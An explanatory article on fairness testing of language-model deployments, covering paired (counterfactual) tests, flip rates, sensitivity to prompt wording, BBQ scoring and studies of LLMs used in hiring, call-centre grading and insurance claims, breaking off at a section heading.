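# Fairness testing of language model deployments and its sensitivity to wording

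## What fairness testing of a language model deployment is

Fairness testing of a language model deployment checks whether a system built on a language model produces different results for people because of a characteristic protected by discrimination law, such as sex, race, age, disability or religion. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the model for its own tasks, is usually responsible for the testing, rather than the developer that trained the model.

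A hypothetical hospital group needs payroll clerks and receives 2,000 CVs. It sends each one to a language model with the instruction "Rate this candidate's suitability for the job from 1 to 5", and it interviews everyone who scores 4 or 5. Before the system goes live, an employee copies Thomas Reed's CV, changes the name to Laura Reed and every "he" to "she", and submits both versions. Thomas gets a 4 and Laura gets a 3. This is a paired test, also known as a counterfactual test, which compares the outputs for two inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic. Repeating the test on 200 CVs gives a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. If the interview decision changes in 24 of the 200 pairs, the flip rate is 12%.

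That may be sex discrimination. But suppose the employee submits Thomas's CV again, unchanged, and this time it gets a 3.

### What the deployer controls

The hospital group did not train the model, but it chooses the instruction, the input data (the CV alone, or the CV with an interview transcript), the model version, and what happens to the score afterwards. Any of these choices can change who gets an interview. In a real counterpart to this example, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5 (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*). With the same scores, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants at a cut-off of 5, White applicants passed more often at 4, and the groups were nearly level at 3. These estimates were imprecise.

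Developers and researchers often report a model's score on a bias benchmark, which is a fixed, published set of questions with a scoring rule. The score describes the model under the benchmark's conditions, and changing even a detail of the setting can change the score. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) reports that all the models it tested stereotyped more when the prompt placed the scene in 1990 than in 2030.

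In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) treats a model and the population of prompts it will receive as a single unit to be tested. GPT-4o produced toxic text in 18.1% of its replies to a benchmark of provocative prompts and in 0.0% of its summaries of conversations. Stereotypes appeared in 2.9% of its replies to a set of harmless benchmark prompts and in 8.9% of the summaries. A company that relied on these benchmarks to assess a summariser would have overestimated the risk of toxicity and underestimated the risk of stereotypes. Bouchard used public datasets as stand-ins for real deployments, so the figures show that risk varies with the prompts, but not how much it would vary in any particular company.

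In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use and scored fairness on each from 0 to 1, with higher scores being fairer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.71 in recruitment and 0.25 in education, while a small Llama model from Meta scored 0.22 in recruitment and 0.87 in education. They conclude that low bias in one area does not reliably carry over to another. But their results also give some support to general scores, because BBQ, a widely used question-answering benchmark for stereotypes, ranks the eight models in roughly the same order as the recruitment test, with the three Llama models last on both. A general score may therefore help the hospital group choose between models, but the group cannot use it to predict how the chosen model will behave with the group's own instruction, CVs and cut-off.

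### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the difference affects what a test can find. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), a paper on correspondence experiments with résumés, describes it as covering practices that "explicitly treat potential employees unequally based upon protected characteristics". Disparate impact means that a neutral rule produces unequal results without a good justification. In guidance on hiring software, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2025) describes it as a selection procedure's "disproportionately large negative effect" on a protected basis.

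The idea of disparate impact comes from the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs at its plant. According to FindLaw's summary, the Court ruled against these requirements because they were unrelated to job performance and disproportionately excluded Black workers, and it did not require proof of intent to discriminate. Federal agencies are now retreating from the doctrine. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the Education Department has dropped its own rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

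A paired test is suited to detecting disparate treatment. Suppose the hospital's model marks down every CV with a gap of more than a year, and more women than men in the pool have such gaps because they stopped work to care for children. Thomas and Laura get the same score because their CVs are copies of each other, including the gap. The paired test therefore shows no difference, even though the rule puts women at a disadvantage. To see that effect, the hospital has to compare the shares of real men and real women who pass. But Gaebler and colleagues point out that a difference between groups in an applicant pool could come from the model or from the applicants' qualifications, so they also ran a paired test.

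A paired test does not exactly match the legal concept of disparate treatment, because that concept involves intent and the test shows only that the output depends on the words the tester changed. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) argue in *What's in a Name?* that changing a name does not test for disparate treatment at all, because a name correlates with race but is not race. A difference in output is then possible evidence of disparate impact, depending on whether something justifies the difference. They note that some legal scholars disagree. The paper's objection is much weaker when the changed word is "female".

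When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and similar signs of race and sex from the applications, the differences between groups in the model's recommendations barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the remaining text. A scorer that never receives the name will pass any test that swaps names, so passing is little evidence that it treats groups fairly.

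### Counterfactual fairness

The standard that a paired test tries to check has a formal name, counterfactual fairness. In plain words, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applied to a language model, with $x$ for the rest of the input, $a$ and $b$ for two values of the protected characteristic and $Y$ for the output, the condition is

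$$P(Y = y \mid x, a) = P(Y = y \mid x, b) \quad \text{for every possible output } y.$$

The equation compares distributions because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If Thomas's CV gets a 4 in 70 of 100 submissions and Laura's gets a 4 in 50, with 3s otherwise, his chance of an interview is 70% and hers 50%. Any single pair of replies could easily have been equal, or even favoured Laura.

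The original definition is more demanding. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare one person's prediction in the actual world with the same person's prediction in a world where the trait is different. In the notation above, their condition is

$$P(Y_a = y \mid x, a) = P(Y_b = y \mid x, a).$$

Both sides concern a person who actually has the trait $a$ and the features $x$. $Y_b$ is the prediction they would get if the trait were $b$ and everything that follows from the trait had changed with it, while background facts that the trait does not cause stayed the same. In the paper's example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A car insurer charges more for red cars without looking at race. Its price still fails the test, because the same driver with a different race would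 have been less likely to own a red car.

Swapping "Laura" for "Thomas" leaves the rest of the CV unchanged, but in the full counterfactual, a man with Laura's abilities might never have had the career gap. The text swap is therefore a narrower test, and people who test language models generally use it. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, require only that the output stay the same for identical inputs "differing only in that attribute". Neither version is the same as demographic parity, which requires equal pass rates. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and causes, while demographic parity concerns only group statistics. If the women in the pool were better qualified, the hospital could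 interview 40% of each sex and still mark down every woman for being a woman.

A model's outputs should sometimes differ between groups. Bouchard contrasts career advice, which should not depend on a student's sex, with clinical guidance, which may have to, since some screening recommendations apply to only one sex. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 16,000 questions built around such cases, including the US military draft, which applies only to men. It reports that, across ten models, existing methods of reducing bias may backfire on these questions. A flip rate measures how sensitive outputs are to a trait, and someone has to decide beforehand whether the task permits any sensitivity. The decision is easy for a payroll clerk's CV, where the applicant's sex should make no difference.

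### Four sources of changed output

Thomas's second score, the 3, came from an identical prompt. Besides the protected characteristic, four things can change what the model returns.

| Source | What changes in the input | Example on Thomas's CV |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Nothing | Ten identical submissions return six 4s and four 3s |
| Paraphrase | Words, grammar or syntax, with the meaning kept | "Rate this candidate's suitability" becomes "How suitable is this applicant?" |
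| Format variation | The layout of the question or the form of the answer | The scale from 1 to 5 becomes lettered options from A to E |
| Task variation | What the model has to do with the same CV | The model ranks Thomas against three other applicants |

Sampling noise arises because a language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this setting does not guarantee identical replies. Two of the services they used added randomness that they could not switch off. Testers usually handle sampling noise by running each prompt many times. Salinas and colleagues submitted each combination of 40 names and 42 prompts 100 times, for a total of 168,000 replies.

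A tester can paraphrase either the instruction or the CV. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instruction by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back, so that "teacher" became "educator" and "fit" became "suitability". Changing the syntax of a CV might turn "I ran the monthly payroll" into "The monthly payroll was run by me". Grammatical changes are not always neutral, because dialect can itself indicate a person's group.

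A paired test also changes the wording, since replacing "Thomas" with "Laura" alters the text as well as the applicant's sex. A model that reacts to any small edit will therefore produce flips even if the applicant's sex has no effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such a swap a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. They measure how much the output changes under a harmless paraphrase of similar size, and compare the effect of the demographic change with this paraphrase baseline. In the hospital's case, a flip rate of 12% would be weak evidence of sex bias if rewording one sentence of each CV also flipped 12% of the decisions.

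Format variation changes the form of the exchange with the model. Software often needs the model's decision as a function call, a structured message that another program can read, and Vohra and Ravikiran tested that form separately from plain text. They also varied the task, having the same models rate a profile from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision, or rank four candidates. A score of 4 can't be compared with second place in a ranking, so results from different tasks can only sensibly be compared by their demographic gaps.

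### What a pass on fixed prompts claims

Many fairness tests end in a verdict such as pass or fail. Parziale and colleagues define a fairness test case by its prompts, the preceding conversation, the model's settings and a threshold that the fairness score must reach to pass. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, describe a procedure for testing candidate-matching software that ends in PASS, INVESTIGATE or FAIL. Their worked example has five job orders, 100 base candidates and nine demographic variants.

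Fixed-prompt certification is the further step of declaring a system fair because it passed such a set in one wording and one format. Write $w$ for the wording and format, and let the gap be the difference between the average scores of the paired CVs:

$$g(w) = E[Y \mid x, a, w] - E[Y \mid x, b, w].$$

The test measures $g$ at one value of $w$, but the certificate is valid only if $g$ stays near zero at the others, including any wording the personnel department later gives the instruction.

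Rewording counts against a fixed-prompt test only if it changes the gap between scores by more than sampling noise would. If a new instruction lowers both Thomas and Laura from an average of 4.0 to 3.2, the gap is still zero and the earlier pass still holds. If the new instruction gives him 3.8 and her 3.4, the earlier pass was true of the old wording but misleading about the system. Evidence that language models are sensitive to prompts therefore does not by itself count against the test.

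Vohra and Ravikiran take the strict view: "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." But when Gaebler and colleagues ran their four reworded instructions on GPT-3.5, the race and sex gaps varied only slightly more than estimation error would predict. The evidence has to show how often, and by how much, a demographic gap changes across the wordings, formats and tasks that deployers use.

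## How deployers build paired tests

A deployer has to measure a demographic gap once before it can find out whether the gap persists when the wording changes. The hospital group's employee measured it with one CV and a search-and-replace, but a test that could support a decision to launch takes more work. The deployer describes the use and the harm it could do, collects prompts, checks whether they mention protected characteristics, decides how to signal the characteristic being tested, makes the pairs, scores them and sets a threshold. A choice at any of these steps can raise or lower the measured gap even if the model stays the same.

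### The use, the harm and the prompts

Bouchard, of the US healthcare company CVS Health, reduces the early steps to three questions: whether the system writes text, sorts cases into classes or recommends items; whether its prompts mention protected characteristics; and which errors matter most to the people involved. A decision tree uses the answers to select a set of metrics. If a system decides who gets help, such as a place on a care programme, the main risk is missing someone who qualifies, so the tester compares false negative rates between groups. If it decides whom to investigate for fraud, the tester compares false positive rates.

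For screening job applicants, the tree leads to pass rates by group. It leads to paired tests only for written text and recommendations. The hospital group has reason to use both, because pass rates can reveal the rule against career gaps that a paired test misses, and a paired test shows whether the name or pronoun itself changes a score.

Deployers should do more testing on uses that could cause more harm. HALF, the set of tests by Mekky and colleagues, weights each area of use by the severity of the harm when it calculates a model's score. If a model scores 0.5 for fairness in medical decisions and 0.9 in summaries, the plain average is 0.7, but it falls to 0.6 if the medical score counts three times as much. The choice of weights is a judgement that experiments can't settle, and a deployer with a single use has no other scores to average. Severity is still a sensible guide to how much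 to test, so the hospital group should run more pairs on the tool that rejects applicants than on one that drafts job adverts.

The prompts should come from the population the system will receive. For the hospital group, these are past CVs joined to the exact instruction it plans to use. This is the "bring your own prompts" method, which Bouchard's open-source library LangFair implements. The user supplies a sample of prompts and a connection to the model. LangFair makes the counterpart of each prompt, collects the replies and computes the metrics from them alone, so it works on models whose internals the deployer can't inspect.

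In the experiments with LangFair, each model gave about 25,000 replies per set of prompts. For some sets that meant 25 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and for another it meant 320 replies to each of 78 pairs. These designs are not equally informative about a deployment, because taking 320 replies to one prompt gives a very exact figure for that prompt but no information about a CV outside the sample. The method also needs a known population of prompts, which a public chatbot lacks. For such systems, Bouchard recommends monitoring live replies.

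Next, the tester searches the prompts for words that refer to a protected characteristic. A system whose prompts contain none satisfies fairness through unawareness. Bouchard considers the risk of counterfactual unfairness substantially lower for such a system, since no explicit word can influence the model's output. But all five prompt sets in the experiments contained such words, including a set of ordinary conversations. A word search can also miss a college or volunteer job that reveals sex or religion in a CV, so the hospital group should keep comparing pass rates even when the search finds nothing.

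### How to signal the characteristic

The tester can state the characteristic outright ("Gender: Female"), imply it with a name or a pronoun, or include a detail from the person's life history, such as captaining a women's rowing team. An outright statement is unambiguous and suits an insurance form with a gender field, but few applicants write their race on a CV, and developers have probably trained their models hardest against reacting to such labels. Names appear almost everywhere, but they can suggest age and class as well as sex and race. Pronouns signal only gender, and many CVs contain none. Life history is often the most realistic signal, but it can also change the person's qualifications. For example, a year of maternity leave signals that the applicant is a woman, but it also removes a year of work experience.

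Ideally, each pair changes only one characteristic, but this is easy to get wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes paired tests for models that grade call-centre employees. Its example of a gender change replaces Michael with Priya, which also changes the employee's apparent ethnicity. In one of its sample name changes, an employee who introduces herself as Monica becomes Dmitri Volkov, which changes gender and apparent ethnicity and adds a surname. If the grade changes, the tester can't tell which of these differences caused it. Replacing Michael with Emily, or Priya with Arjun, would have changed the gender while keeping the apparent ethnicity the same.

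### Word lists, metamorphic rules and model rewriting

The easiest way to make pairs is with a word list. The tester lists words that refer to each group, such as "he", "his" and "father" for men, and matches each with a counterpart. A program then swaps each word for its counterpart. LangFair uses this method. The tester can also write templates, which are sentences with blanks for the matched words, such as "[Name] has run a payroll for six years."

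Replacing gendered words one for one can introduce grammatical errors. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "we promoted her" but to "his" in "her team", so a program with a single replacement for "her" will produce either "we promoted his" or "him team". Changing "she has" to "they has" breaks the verb agreement. One CV in the pair then contains an error, and the model may score it lower for that reason.

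A swap can also change a fact even when the result is grammatical. Changing "Thomas and his wife" to "Laura and her wife" alters the applicant's apparent sexual orientation as well as sex. Bouchard adds that word lists can't fully capture age and disability, that non-binary identities are hard to map, and that terms differ between cultures and go out of date. Templates avoid broken grammar if the tester checks each sentence, but a few dozen tidy sentences don't closely resemble the text of 2,000 CVs.

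Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers use it on programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The hospital group doesn't know whether Thomas deserves a 3 or a 4, but it can still set a rule that two inputs differing only in the name must get the same score. Another rule might be that adding "I use a screen reader" to a clerk's CV must not lower the score. A third might be that changing sex and ethnicity together must not change the score, which could reveal a penalty that affects Black women but neither Black men nor white women.

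Such rules make the tester's assumptions explicit, and a program can check the rules on thousands of inputs. But the tester still needs a word list or some other way to produce the second input, which can introduce errors. A rule may be wrong for the task, since some medical screening recommendations should depend on sex. A model can also obey all three rules by giving every CV a score of 3.

A language model can write the second version instead. It can keep verbs and pronouns in agreement, and it can work a cue into a long conversation that contains no words from a replacement list. It typically errs by changing more than the tester asked for. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues quote a call in which the speech recogniser had rendered an employee's words as "are is soon unable able to cancel our refund". The rewriting model was instructed only to make the style more direct, but it returned a fluent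 sentence explaining that the payments were final and the company could not refund them. A grader could reasonably give the second version more credit for clarity.

To signal a disability in the same call, the model added an exchange in which the employee asks for patience because background noise makes it hard to hear, and the customer answers kindly. This also makes the customer friendlier, which could change the answer to a question on the grading form about whether the customer had a positive experience. Testers who use a model to rewrite text therefore have to check the pairs, preferably with people who know the questions the system will answer.

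### Scoring the pairs

For $N$ pairs, let $Y_i^a$ and $Y_i^b$ be the decisions on the two versions of CV number $i$, and $s_i^a$ and $s_i^b$ the scores behind them. The two usual metrics are

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Y_i^a \neq Y_i^b]$$

and

$$\text{mean absolute score difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i^a - s_i^b|.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they agree. Suppose the hospital group tests five CVs, each once under Thomas's name and once under Laura's, and interviews everyone who scores 4 or more.

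| CV | Score as Thomas | Score as Laura | Who gets an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Thomas only |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Laura only |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Both |

Two of the five decisions flip, so the flip rate is 40%. Three CVs have scores one point apart, so the mean absolute score difference is 0.6. Yet three Thomases and three Lauras get interviews. Both metrics ignore direction, so a flip against Laura counts the same as a flip against Thomas. The average signed difference, which is the gap $g$ from the previous section, is only 0.2 points in Thomas's favour. A flip rate of 40% is a serious fault in a hiring system, because interviews then depend on something arbitrary, but on its own it isn't evidence that the system puts women at a disadvantage.

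Systems that write text need another measure. ROUGE-L, a standard score for comparing two texts, finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose a model summarises the two CVs as "Thomas managed his team well" and "Laura managed her team well". The shared series is "managed team well", so the score is 6/10, although the summaries are equivalent. Bouchard therefore advises masking the words that refer to a protected group before computing the score. Masking the names and pronouns here raises the score to 1.

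Masking doesn't help when the score misses a difference that matters. A word-by-word comparison treats all word changes alike, so if Laura's summary reads "Laura supported her team well", the masked score is still 0.8, even though "supported" makes her sound like an assistant. LangFair also offers cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Its sentiment measure compares how positive the replies are for each group and equals 0 when they are equally positive.

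These measures depend heavily on the task. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cosine similarity was 0.900 between paired summaries of conversations but only 0.510 between paired replies to open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". Bouchard takes the low figure as a sign that models respond in systematically different ways to the two groups. That may be right, but an open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers, so two replies to the same prompt would probably also differ a good deal. A summary has to follow the conversation, which leaves less room for variation. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to measure the similarity between repeated replies to the same prompt and use it as a baseline.

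The sentiment results are easier to interpret because randomness tends to average out across thousands of replies, which makes a large difference in average tone harder to attribute to noise. GPT-4o-mini's difference was 0.002 on the summaries and 0.137 on prompts about whether it agreed with a stereotype.

### Setting a threshold

LangFair returns numbers, and the deployer decides whether they are acceptable. Bouchard prescribes no thresholds, arguing that the acceptable level depends on the law, the use and the people affected. CAFFE, the testing framework by Parziale and colleagues, instead includes a threshold in each test case. This helps because a threshold recorded before the run is harder to relax after a bad result.

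A threshold of zero flips would fail almost any model whose replies vary. A looser threshold requires enough pairs to estimate the flip rate precisely. Suppose the hospital group allows flips in 15% of pairs and finds them in 12% of its 200 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5%, so the pass is uncertain even for the wording the group tested.

Deployers need a separate criterion for judging whether the flips favour one version over the other. Suppose 18 of the 24 flips in the hospital's test favour Thomas and 6 favour Laura. If the two directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the result is good evidence that changing the name and pronouns from Thomas's to Laura's lowers scores. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur more than half the time, so that result would be very weak evidence. Statisticians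 call this comparison McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs that flipped, which is why a test with few flips can rarely establish a direction.

### Grading call-centre employees

Supervisors in call centres have traditionally reviewed fewer than 5% of calls. A language model can grade all of them, and the grades affect pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, tested 18 models on 3,000 real calls from 12 industries. The calls averaged about 20 minutes, and the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 11.2%. The models answered yes-or-no questions from a grading form, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and wrote coaching notes with separate scores for strengths and areas to improve.

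The researchers varied 13 things about each call. Some were signs of the employee's sex, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others were background facts, such as the employee's earlier grades or the customer's status, and the rest concerned the employee's manner of speaking. For traits with several values, they compared every pair, so six ethnic groups gave 15 comparisons per call.

GPT-4o located the passages to change. Claude 4 Sonnet then checked each version in which the words of the call had changed to see whether it kept the original meaning. It rejected 16% of the versions with added ethnic cues, 20% of those with added religious cues, and almost none of those in which only a name changed. Human checkers judged that about 98% of the remaining versions with added cues kept their meaning.

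| What changed | Flip rate, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.44% |
| Ethnicity, by name and speech cues | 9.71% |
| Customer's status | 9.64% |
| Religion, by name and speech cues | 9.24% |
| Earlier grades | 9.00% |
| Direct or deferential style | 7.63% |
| Formality | 7.07% |
| Politeness | 6.93% |
| Sex | 6.78% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.25% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.02% |

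Changing the notes from earlier coaching sessions had the largest effect, though it doesn't involve a protected characteristic. It flipped 16.44% of the answers and moved the improvement score by an average of 25.61 points out of 100. This is a problem for an employee whose past criticism affects the grading of a new call. The study's headline range of about 5% to 13% consists of each model's average flip rate across all the changes, including this one, so it does not measure discrimination by sex, ethnicity or religion.

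Changing the employee's sex flipped 6.78% of the answers, and changing how polite or formal the employee sounded flipped about 7%. If ordinary rewording flips that many answers, 6.78% is weak evidence of a reaction to sex in particular. A true paraphrase baseline would be a better comparison, because some of the style changes were strong (one version made the employee impolite) and a change of name alters far fewer words.

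Speech cues raised the flip rate for ethnicity from 6.02% to 9.71%. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret the increase as implicit bias that remains even when changing names has fairly little effect on a model's judgments. But the cues also add content, such as the employee saying "howdy folks" in one sample and a remark about morning chai in another. A model could rate small talk as unprofessional regardless of the speaker's ethnicity, so the extra 3.69 points could come from the cue's meaning, informality or length.

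Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average flip rate of the 18 models, at 5.41%, but the test may have favoured it because it included only pairs whose two versions Claude 4 Sonnet had already judged to mean the same. Accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human graders on 79.45% of answers and had a flip rate of 10.91%, while a low-effort setting of GPT-5 mini agreed on 81.16% and had a flip rate of 6.28%.

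The study's 30 questions also vary in wording, with five versions of each of six criteria. One criterion appears both as "Did the agent fail to help the customer?" and as "Did the agent choose not to assist the customer?" These are not quite the same question, since an agent can fail to help without choosing not to. The headline flip rates average over the wordings, which is better than using a single one but hides any differences between them.

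In a separate trial, when the researchers added an instruction to be fair, the average flip rate fell by 4.23 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.47 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and rose by 0.26 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So for some models, the deployer's instruction changes the flip rate about as much as the models differ from one another.

### What identical repeats can rule out

To measure sampling noise, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also sent the original transcripts several times unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 would have looked about equally unfair from the pairs alone, with flip rates of 10.57% and 10.88%. On the identical repeats, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped on 0.00% and DeepSeek-R1 on 9.00%.

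For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the control rules out sampling noise as the main explanation, so something in the altered text changed the answers. But the repeats contain no edits, so they don't show that the model reacted to a protected characteristic. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text, but a different answer when any few words change, would produce exactly these figures. The researchers describe the model as "deterministic but biased", but the repeats only support "deterministic".

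For DeepSeek-R1, it's tempting to subtract 9.00 from 10.88 and conclude that the changes had almost no effect. The subtraction understates the effect. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers yes to one version of a call and $q$ the probability for the other. Two replies to the first version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two replies to the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One reply to each version disagrees with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The excess of this last figure over the average of the first two is

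$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2.$$

A deployment can be unfair even when its flip rate is close to its repeat rate. If changing a name raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 70%, the pairs disagree 50% of the time and repeats of the same prompt disagree 46% of the time on average, so an effect of 20 percentage points produces an excess of only 4. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1's excess of 1.88 points would fit a typical shift of about 14 points per call, if the altered calls were as noisy as the originals. That shift could go in either direction and come from any of the edits.

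Deployers can account for random variation in replies by running every version many times and comparing the share of yes answers, as in the example where Thomas passed 70 times out of 100 and Laura 50. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues collected only one reply per altered transcript. They set the temperature to 0 for most models, which limits this variation, but ran the GPT-5 models at 1, the only setting those models allowed with adjustable reasoning effort.

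### Assessing insurance claims

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues used the same method to audit six models on vehicle insurance claims, with fewer, more tightly controlled changes. They gave each model a photograph of the damaged vehicle, the vehicle's value and the coverage limits. They varied the gender field (Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified), showed or hid the claimant's name, and included or left out a written account of the accident. This produced 16 versions of each of 1,388 claims, and 133,248 assessments across the six models. The models decided whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

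The audit avoids two weaknesses of the call-centre study by keeping the direction of each difference and correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction is important because the design produces 432 comparisons, and about 20 would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% level. After the correction, nine remained significant.

Seven of the nine significant differences came from GPT-4o, one from GPT-5 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant difference in any version. The only significant difference between men and women came from GPT-4o, which paid men $128.22 more on average when the prompt contained the name but no written account. When the prompt contained both, none of the six models treated men and women significantly differently.

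The other eight differences involved the values Non-binary or Not Specified, which a test of men against women would leave out. GPT-4o paid claimants with an unspecified gender $287.85 more than women when the prompt had a name and no account. But each value of the gender field was paired with only one name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), and every named claimant with an unspecified gender was Taylor. When Huang and colleagues removed the names, the differences in favour of Not Specified were no longer significant, so the model may have reacted to "Taylor" rather than to the unspecified gender. Using several names for each value would have shown which one caused the differences.

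Each model assessed each version of a claim once, at the default temperature. A single run is adequate for estimating an average payment over 1,388 claims, because noise in individual replies largely cancels out and the significance test accounts for the rest. It would not show whether a particular claimant lost money because of the gender field.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a deployer should audit the model together with the prompt it will use, because removing the name or the account changed which differences were significant. This is sound advice for an insurer whose form sends a name but no account, since five of the nine significant differences appeared in that version. The evidence that the size of the gaps changed is weaker. A gap can be significant in one version and narrowly miss significance in another while barely changing in size, and the researchers acknowledge that they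 did not test the change directly. For five of the six models, a comparison of men and women would have given the same result in all four combinations of name and account. To show that a prompt change altered the gap, a tester has to estimate $g(w_1)-g(w_2)$, the difference between the gaps under two versions of the prompt, along with its margin of error.

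## Experiments that reword fixed bias benchmarks

Published bias benchmarks have fixed questions and scoring rules, which makes it easier to test whether rewording the questions or changing their layout affects the score. Several of these experiments use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions in nine categories, including age, disability, race and religion.

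### How BBQ scores a model

In one BBQ item, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman did not arrive on time. The question is "Who was the secretary?", and the options are "The man", "The woman" and "Not enough information". Nothing in the story indicates who the secretary was, so the context is ambiguous and the correct answer is "Not enough information", which researchers call the "unknown" option.

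A disambiguated context adds the missing facts. In one version, the man was running the meeting and the woman was taking the notes, which fits the stereotype. Another version swaps their roles. BBQ also pairs each question with its opposite, here "Who was the board chair?", so a model that always picks the man gives one stereotyped and one counter-stereotyped answer, which cancel out.

For ambiguous contexts, the score multiplies two quantities: how far the model's definite answers lean towards the stereotype, and how often it gives a definite answer at all. With $s$ stereotyped and $c$ counter-stereotyped answers to $n$ questions, the score is

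$$\left(\frac{2s}{s+c}-1\right)\times\frac{s+c}{n}=\frac{s-c}{n}.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 ambiguous questions with 180 "unknown", 14 stereotyped and 6 counter-stereotyped answers. The lean is 2 × 14/20 − 1 = 0.4. The model gives a definite answer a tenth of the time, so the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

Suppose a new layout makes the same model answer "unknown" less often, so that it gives 120 "unknown", 46 stereotyped and 34 counter-stereotyped answers. The lean falls to 0.15, but the share of definite answers rises to 40%, so the score rises to 0.06. Stereotyped answers do now outnumber counter-stereotyped ones by 12 instead of 8. But the model's guesses have become less stereotyped, and a reader who saw only the score could conclude the opposite.

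A model can get a BBQ score of zero by answering "unknown", but some deployed models don't have that option. The hospital group's CV scorer, for example, has to give every applicant a number.

The score for disambiguated contexts measures whether the model is more accurate when the facts fit the stereotype than when they contradict it. If it is right 95% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, the score is 0.10. This assumes that both kinds of question are equally common and that the model never answers "unknown".

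### Early tests with templates

Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers had found that wording affects bias scores. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the fill-in-the-blank sentences that earlier studies had used to test for bias. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, on four tasks. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. They changed "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]" to "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION] due to the situation" and compared the model's scores for male and female versions of each sentence.

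Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine of the 13, a significant difference in favour of men stopped being significant, and in three a significant difference appeared. Only one template went from favouring men to favouring women. As with the insurance claims, a result that crosses the significance threshold may have changed very little.

The changes were much larger when RoBERTa had to fill in a missing word. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", it associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the figure to 67%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Seshadri and colleagues did not require their edits to be exact paraphrases, and a change of tense alters the meaning slightly, but it should not change which gender the model associates with positive traits. *The Tail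 Wagging the Dog* (2022), written at about the same time, reports consistent findings from more models and a wider range of changes in syntax.

These results are a reason to distrust a benchmark with only a few templates, but they are weak evidence about current systems, which developers train to follow instructions in many wordings.

### Twenty-six models and ten prompts

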